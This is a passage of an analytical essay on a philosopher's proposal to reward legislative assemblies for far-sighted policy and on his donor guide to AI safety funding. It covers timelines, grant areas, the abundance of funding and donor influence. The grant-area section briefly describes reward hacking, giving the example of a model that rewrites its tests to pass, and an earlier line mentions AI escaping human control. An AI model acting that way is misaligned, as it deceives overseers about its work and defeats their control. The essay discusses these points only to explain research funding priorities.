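Suppose there are assemblies in 2030, 2060 and 2090, and the one in 2090 is the last. If members in 2060 expect it to ignore what they did, they gain nothing by adopting far-sighted policies or judging their predecessors carefully. Members in 2030 can foresee this, so they have no reason to look ahead either. This reasoning from the last step to the first is called backward induction, and it can remove the incentive to look ahead however many assemblies come before the last.

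By the same reasoning, the chain works if people trust the last assembly to judge fairly. If members in 2060 expect a fair judgement in 2090, they will judge fairly themselves, and members in 2030 can rely on them to do so. In a longer chain, each assembly has to be confident that the next one is confident about the one after that, and so on to the end. How much confidence they need depends on the size of the bonus and how much they want to follow the rules anyway.

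John thinks organisers could create this trust by choosing final auditors with a known commitment to justice. He points out that jurors judge reasonably well without outside reward, and that the last generation would naturally want to reward people who had helped it. Juries do show that ordinary people can take such a duty seriously, but jurors decide a narrow question after hearing both sides. Assembly members might have to predict how auditors not yet born will behave a century later. John accepts that the scheme would fail if the last auditor's motives were in doubt.

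### A chain with no known end

In the "Infinite Justice" version, nobody knows when the chain will end. A government could abolish the assembly, or society could collapse, but each assembly thinks it likely that at least two more will follow. The unravelling therefore has no known last assembly to start from.

Without bonuses, the rational politicians in John's model always choose short-sighted policies. With bonuses, several patterns of behaviour can be self-sustaining, depending on what members expect their successors to reward. If they expect successors to reward a 100-year outlook, their best choice is to adopt one. But if they expect successors to pay everyone regardless of outlook, they can keep favouring the present and pay their predecessors on the same terms. This corrupt pattern can continue without a conspiracy as long as each assembly expects the next to be lenient.

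John has three reasons for expecting the far-sighted pattern. The first is that officials find it rewarding to follow the mandate of their office. He cites limited evidence from a Japanese survey in which a sizable minority of parents chose a different party when asked to vote on behalf of their children. He proposed the bonuses because a mandate alone might be too weak, but a motive too weak to make members accept large sacrifices could still tip them toward honesty when honesty and corruption are both stable.

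He also expects members to settle on the far-sighted pattern because it is the only one anyone will explain to them. Game theorists call this a Schelling point, an outcome people choose because it stands out and they expect others to choose it too. But paying everyone also stands out, and it avoids the work of judging 30 years of policy.

His last reason is that a government would abolish a corrupt assembly, and its members would then lose their bonuses. People who had suffered from an earlier assembly's neglect would have a motive to complain, but only about harm that arrives within a generation or so. Living voters will not feel harm that arrives in 300 years, so a government might never abolish an assembly that protected the next 30 years and neglected everything after.

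John's safeguard against repeal also weakens this argument. He wants a special panel to judge and pay former members even after a government has abolished the assembly, so that members can trust they will be paid. If the panel paid automatically, abolition would no longer threaten corrupt members. If it judged them on merit, no successor would judge the panel, and members would again have to trust a final tribunal. The three reasons make a far-sighted start more likely than a corrupt one, but they give much less assurance that members will keep looking centuries ahead.

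### Siegmann's proof

In an appendix to John's chapter, the economist Charlotte Siegmann works out when the far-sighted pattern can be a subgame-perfect equilibrium. This means that no assembly can gain by departing from the pattern while the others follow it, at any stage, even after somebody has broken the rules. In her model, members who choose far-sighted policies suffer a personal, political or reputational loss. Members can earn one bonus for good policy and another for judging their predecessors properly.

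The policy bonus has to be worth at least as much to members today as what they give up by choosing the far-sighted policy. If successors cannot tell which policy an assembly chose, they pay the bonus anyway. The harder short-sighted policies are to detect, the larger the bonus has to be.

Siegmann adds the judging bonus because she assumes that auditors enjoy giving rewards, and so may pay predecessors who do not deserve it. She uses γ (gamma) for the benefit an auditor gets from each unit of reward given to predecessors. If γ is 0.2, awarding $10,000 is as good for the auditor as receiving $2,000. She uses δ (delta) for the share of a bonus's value that is lost over the whole wait of about 30 years, through impatience, the risk of death and the risk of repeal. If δ is 0.6, a future bonus of $10,000 is worth $4,000 today. The key condition is:

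γ < 1 − δ

In other words, giving a dollar to one's predecessors must be worth less than the prospect of receiving a dollar 30 years later.

To take an invented example, suppose δ is 0.6 and an earlier assembly has not earned its $10,000 bonus. If γ is 0.2, the auditors gain the equivalent of $2,000 by paying it anyway. A judging bonus of just over $5,000 will deter them, because it is worth just over $2,000 today. The next assembly must then refuse that $5,000 to auditors who judged badly, and a judging bonus of about $2,500 is enough to make it do so. The required bonus halves at each step, so the threat remains affordable.

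If γ is 0.5, the first auditors gain $5,000 by paying the undeserved bonus, and deterring them takes a judging bonus of $12,500. Each later judging bonus has to be 25 per cent larger than the one before, so the tenth would be about $93,000. Nobody could believe a promise to keep raising the bonuses forever, so the scheme fails.

John thinks γ will usually be low enough, because people value their own money at least several times as much as a stranger's. The long gap between assemblies also helps keep γ low, since auditors will seldom know the people they are judging. But a retired member who offered auditors a share of the bonus would raise γ.

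The discount is more worrying. Suppose members have a 90 per cent chance of surviving for 30 years, discount for impatience at 2 per cent a year, and expect a 1 per cent chance of repeal each year. A bonus then keeps about 36 per cent of its value (0.9 × 0.98³⁰ × 0.99³⁰), so γ has to be below 0.36. If the yearly chance of repeal is 3 per cent, the limit falls to about 0.20. Israel's office for future generations lasted five years and Hungary's lasted four. An office with a 20 per cent chance of repeal each year would have about one chance in 800 of lasting 30 years. An advisory assembly should face a lower risk of repeal, but the risk would have to be far lower for the bonus to keep much of its value.

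Members must also believe they can do the job well enough to earn the bonus, so John warns against making the standards too demanding. Even if γ is low enough, Siegmann's proof shows only that the far-sighted pattern can sustain itself. Whether members would adopt it or the corrupt pattern depends on what they expect each other to do.

### How far ahead the scheme could reach

John acknowledges that nobody has tried anything like this scheme, and he is unsure whether real officials would respond to the bonuses as his model assumes. He suggests small experiments in cooperation between generations. Researchers could have successive groups of volunteers judge and pay one another to see whether they became lenient, though a 30-year wait would be hard to reproduce.

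John expects the scheme to be somewhat harder to introduce than other recent reforms. But he rejects the argument that voters would never support a body that pushes them to do more than they would choose to on their own. People vote to ban eggs from caged hens, for example, while still buying them.

*Representing future generations in the political process* describes a proposal by the AI researcher Paul Christiano that would avoid part of the wait. Each year, people would answer a survey on whether particular policies from 10, 20 or 30 years earlier had been mistakes, and traders in prediction markets would forecast future answers about current policies. Officials would get an estimate immediately but have no personal stake in it unless somebody also tied their pay to the result.

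John thinks that even if his scheme worked, it might lead officials to consider the next hundred to thousand years, but very probably not the next million. Covering a thousand years would take about 33 successive audits. He sees some overlap between the interests of people in the two periods, because both groups will benefit from a healthy environment, more knowledge and human survival. Where their interests differ, he expects the scheme to fail the people who live later. This is a serious shortfall by his own longtermist standards. He suggests future work could look for narrower incentives to prevent catastrophes that would permanently end civilisation.

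## A donor's strategy for AI safety and governance

Private donors can pay for work on catastrophic risks without waiting for a legislature to reform itself. *The Foundation Layer* is John's guide for donors who want to prepare for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he describes as AI that can do everything humans can. He now manages a fund that follows the guide's advice.

### John's grantmaking record

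John has also spoken about philanthropy and advocacy strategy at Brown, Columbia, Harvard and Oxford, according to Longview Philanthropy. The clearest total for his career comes from his time at Longview, where he advised donors on $60 million or more in grants. A larger figure of more than 100 grants worth over $70 million also appears online, but it is unclear whether this covers his whole career, only his advice, or money from his present fund. The Effective Institutions Project gives no total on the fund's donation page.

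John's independent work after Longview had a modest budget. Neel Nanda, who leads a Google DeepMind team that studies how AI models work internally, has a budget on Manifund to give away as he sees fit. Manifund's *Neel Nanda* lists two payments for "philanthropic advising", of $20,000 and $30,000. According to the comment approving the grant on Manifund, some of John's plans could stay private, and a large prize for work on biosecurity would be welcome.

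An adviser's results are hard to measure because they consist of other people's donations. Open Philanthropy's *Effective Institutions Project AI governance work* records a grant of $400,000 over two years to John's current employer for fundraising, donor advice, research and outreach. If donors gave $4 million to AI governance after this work, the grant would seem to have raised ten times its value. But if they would have given $3 million anyway, the work added only $1 million. Outsiders rarely know how much donors would have given anyway, and advisers may not know either.

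### The argument of *The Foundation Layer*

John argues that human-level AI may be only a few years away. It could escape human control, help people make new weapons, or allow a small group to gain extreme political or economic power. He thinks people already know most of the remedies, and that small philanthropic sums have achieved a great deal. A donor who accepts these claims should give soon.

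Many specialists share his view of the dangers. In October 2022 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, held a workshop with researchers from universities, policy institutes and AI companies. According to the OECD's summary (2023), the researchers agreed that future AI could pose existential risks and that governments should pay attention. The dangers they listed included cyberweapons that use AI, and companies or governments using AI to disempower citizens.

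The same experts named the lack of robust methods for aligning AI with human goals as a major unsolved problem. Researchers have made progress since, but they still cannot guarantee that a powerful model will do what its developers intend. John's claim about known remedies is therefore stronger for pandemic defences, where engineers can test a filter or a sensor, than for loss of control, where donors to alignment research are mostly funding the search for a remedy.

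Recent events give some support to his claim about what donors can achieve. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four outside evaluators: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays. John's fund supports model audits, so this is the kind of progress he wants.

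Donors helped fund some of these evaluators. Nanda's Manifund budget, for instance, provided $10,000 for a Transluce project on democratic oversight of AI. But Goodfire is a start-up with commercial investors, and OpenAI had its own reasons to invite scrutiny, including pressure from courts and governments. The agreements show that a leading company will now accept outside assessors, but they don't show that philanthropy caused it to do so.

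### Five areas for grants

The Foundation Layer Fund gives to five areas, including alignment science, which the Effective Institutions Project describes as aiming to make AI reliably follow instructions. One difficulty is reward hacking, in which a model scores well in training without doing the task. A model rewarded whenever its code passes a set of tests, for example, might learn to rewrite the tests. Experiments on reward hacking can be cheap. Nanda gave $7,900 to a project that tried to reduce it by changing the training process.

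The fund also supports technology to stop dangerous capabilities from spreading and to check whether countries comply with international treaties. Suppose two rival states agree to limit the computing power used to train any model. Each will suspect the other of cheating, and neither will let foreign inspectors read its companies' code. Special hardware could report how much computing a data centre had done without revealing what it was for. The system would have to resist tampering by a government that owns the building, and it would miss undeclared data centres.

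Defences against pandemics are useful wherever a disease comes from. Laboratories can sequence the genetic material in sewage to spot an unfamiliar virus early, and better masks and air cleaning can slow its spread. A good mask would still block the virus if an attacker had used AI to help design it. A donor can therefore support this work even if they are unsure how soon AGI will arrive.

To prevent power concentration, the fund supports model audits, human oversight of advanced AI, AI tools that help people coordinate, and economic mechanism design. An audit might look for hidden loyalties, for example by checking whether a developer has secretly trained its model to favour one politician. Economic mechanism design could mean designing rules for sharing the income from AI if most people can no longer earn much from their labour. Of the five areas, preventing power concentration is the closest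 to John's doctoral research.

The remaining area is talent and infrastructure for the other four. Grants here can also be very small. Nanda made two payments totalling about $5,100 towards a semester of activities to draw people in Warsaw into AI safety. The benefits are slow and uncertain, since most people who attend an introductory course never work in the field, and those who do may need years of training.

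These aims can conflict. An AI that reliably follows instructions will also follow a would-be dictator's, so progress on alignment makes safeguards against power concentration more important. Nonproliferation creates a similar problem because it limits control of dangerous models to a few actors. A donor who supported only alignment and nonproliferation could make a takeover by a small group easier.

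### Political giving

Laws and treaties need political support, and American tax law affects how donors can pay for it. Charities registered under section 501(c)(3) may do only limited lobbying and may not back candidates, but gifts to them are tax-deductible. 501(c)(4) groups may lobby freely and do some electoral work, but gifts to them are not deductible. The Effective Institutions Project is a 501(c)(3), so John's fund cannot support election campaigns, and donors who want to do so must give separately.

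*Stop donating to AI safety research* argues that donors should move their giving from research charities to political advocacy, even if they lose the tax deduction. It says that research charities already have plenty of money, while advocacy lacks it. For a donor who saves 35 cents in tax on each deductible dollar, a $100,000 gift to a research charity costs $65,000. The same $65,000 buys only $65,000 of advocacy, which must do about 54 per cent more good per dollar to match the research gift.

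That is a modest hurdle if advocacy really is so short of money. The effect of a political gift is harder to judge, because opponents can respond by spending more. A campaign that ties AI safety to one party may also lose all its gains at the next election. John wants donors of all parties and countries to take part, which would lower that risk.

### Whether to give now or wait

MacAskill, John's co-author on the institutional reforms, has defended a much more patient approach to giving. He and Tom Davidson work at Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. In its podcast episode *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, they suggest that donors should spend most of their money during an intelligence explosion, a period when AI speeds up AI research and capabilities rise very fast. They think markets have not priced in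 this possibility, so a donor who invests now could plausibly end up with 10 to 100 times as much. They also deny that money will become useless once AGI arrives. They present this as early-stage research.

A simple calculation shows what their argument needs. Waiting does more good than giving now if:

q × R × v > 1

Here R is the number of times the investment multiplies, q is the chance that the donor will be able and willing to use the money well later, and v is the good done by a later dollar compared with a dollar today. If R is 10 and q is 50 per cent, waiting is better if a later dollar does more than a fifth as much good as a dollar today. If R is 100, the threshold falls to a fiftieth.

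But the boom that enriches one patient donor would enrich others too. Suppose each doubling of total spending on AI safety does the same amount of good. The value of an extra dollar is then inversely proportional to total spending, so if spending also grows tenfold, v falls to 0.1. With R at 10 and q at 50 per cent, the left side of the formula is now 0.5, and giving today does twice as much good as waiting. With R at 100, it is 5, and waiting does five times as much good as giving today. The case for patience therefore depends on the donor's investments growing much faster than everyone else's giving.

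When to spend also depends on what the donor wants to fund. During an intelligence explosion, a donor might pay AI systems to do alignment research in a week that would take people years, so money for research could be worth more later. John's case for spending soon is most convincing for slower work that money cannot speed up so easily, such as negotiating a treaty, installing air filters in schools, or earning officials' trust.

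*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, reports that all its authors expect AI to become able to replace the best human AI researchers in 2027, unless people deliberately slow development a lot. They put the chance of AI beating top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at between 35 and 65 per cent. Their main evidence is an estimate of how much AI is already speeding up research at one company. If they are right, a doctoral scholarship awarded now would produce results too late, and a donor in a hurry should prefer people who can start work at once.

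Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan also expect capabilities to keep improving quickly. But in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), they argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on how quickly people and organisations change than on what the models can do. A hospital may take years to reorganise around a system that already outperforms its doctors. Such delays would give donors more time and make slow institutional reform more worthwhile than it looks on John's timetable.

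They also call societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks, so they and John might both fund pandemic protection while disagreeing about timing. The disagreement matters more for funding talent, because a five-year programme could be one of the best grants available or a waste, depending on who is right.

### How scarce the money is

John's advice also assumes that AI safety is short of money. That was easier to believe before AI companies became so valuable. *The third wave of American philanthropy* (Ransohoff, 2026) reports that in May 2026 the OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI's nonprofit parent, held 26 per cent of the company, a stake worth about $220 billion. Anthropic's seven founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their wealth, and the company matches its employees' donations.

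A contributor to Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* estimates the combined philanthropic assets at perhaps $400 billion. Spending a tenth of that each year would come to $40 billion, about 2,000 times the $20 million a year that John's employer expected to oversee. The contributor stresses how uncertain this spending is, because it depends on two companies' share prices and on how fast donors give. A 10 per cent fall in OpenAI's value would by itself cut the assets by about $22 billion.

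Much of this money will go to other causes. *AI safety funder bulletin*, a survey of current funders, lists the OpenAI Foundation's causes as life sciences, economic impact, supporting communities and AI resilience. Resilience covers biosecurity, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models and the effects of AI on young people. The foundation's *Resilience in the age of AI* puts its resilience grants at more than $130 million and its planned spending across all its work at over $1 billion in a year and $25 billion in the longer run. The resilience grants alone exceed all the money John is known to have advised on in his career.

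Older foundations are also giving more, with different priorities. Ten of them, including Ford, Mellon and MacArthur, have committed about $100 million a year for five years to a joint programme covering the arts, work, democracy, education and security (MacArthur Foundation, *Humanity AI commits $500 million to build a people-centered future for AI*). Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* lists grants of $500,000 each to the AI Now Institute, which studies accountability for AI's effects on labour, climate and government, and the Center for Democracy and Technology, which defends civil liberties. Such grants may help to limit power concentration, but they do little for alignment or treaty verification.

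Money is therefore becoming plentiful overall, but some kinds of work may stay underfunded. A foundation whose wealth consists of OpenAI shares can pay for pandemic defences without lowering the value of those shares, but it has less reason to pay for work towards a treaty that would stop OpenAI from training its next model. The technology news site TNW points out that the money from founders' shares, employees' shares and corporate budgets all comes from the same few companies. As an example, it cites Anthropic's commitments, which include $150 million to place 1,000 fellows inside nonprofits.

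A donor with no stake in AI companies can do the most good where those companies' money is least likely to go. Treaty verification and model audits, both of which John lists, are good candidates. The influx of money also strengthens his case for funding talent, since people are needed to judge the applications and do the work. That conclusion is plausible, though it suits philanthropic advisers, whose services become more valuable as donors grow richer.

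### Whether donors should steer public policy

Rich donors who pay for research, draft laws and campaigns on AI get a hearing for their priorities that other citizens do not get, though voters did not elect them and cannot remove them. Where a gift is tax-deductible, taxpayers bear part of the cost. John has argued that governments owe a justification to the people they rule, and it seems fair to ask the same of anyone who pays to shape what governments do.

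Longview's work with the OECD is a mild example. Open Philanthropy recommended €720,000 for Longview to collaborate with the OECD on possible policies to reduce existential risk from AI. Hamish Hobbs, a policy adviser, attended the OECD's 2022 workshop for Longview, and John was not on the list of participants. The workshop was closed, and staff from Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI attended. Governments remained free to reject any policies the project developed, but a private funder had helped decide which dangers an intergovernmental body would study.

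Critics have attacked the wider network of donors for opposite reasons. Longview and Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, have close links to effective altruism, a movement that looks for ways to do the most good. Wang (2026) alleges in *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* that the movement's members used political committees, foundations and research groups in a planned effort to win public support for a government-mandated slowdown. Forlini (2026) reports in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* that the Trump administration has accused the movement of promoting AI "doom". Williams (2026) argues in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* that the movement is too close to AI companies to oppose them.

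Wang's charge of coordination is a weak objection, because people who agree about a danger usually work together, and AI companies lobby too. Without philanthropic money, officials would hear mostly from firms that profit from fast development. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, also argues that philanthropy can act before regulators do, according to TNW. These are good reasons to want some independent money in the debate, but they do not show that a handful of donors should decide which independent experts get paid.

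Having donors from all parties and countries, as John urges, would help with partisanship. Grants backed by both conservatives and progressives are harder to dismiss as one side's project, and donors outside America and Britain might notice risks that others miss. It would do less to reduce unequal influence, because the donors would still be millionaires. Publishing every policy grant, with the reasons for it, would at least let other people see and contest the choices.

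Williams's complaint about ties to industry is harder to answer, because it concerns the money donors could lose. A donor who holds $1 billion in AI shares to give away later would lose $200 million if a new treaty cut the share price by a fifth. Selling the shares first would remove the conflict of interest, but the donor would give up the returns that MacAskill and Davidson recommend waiting for.
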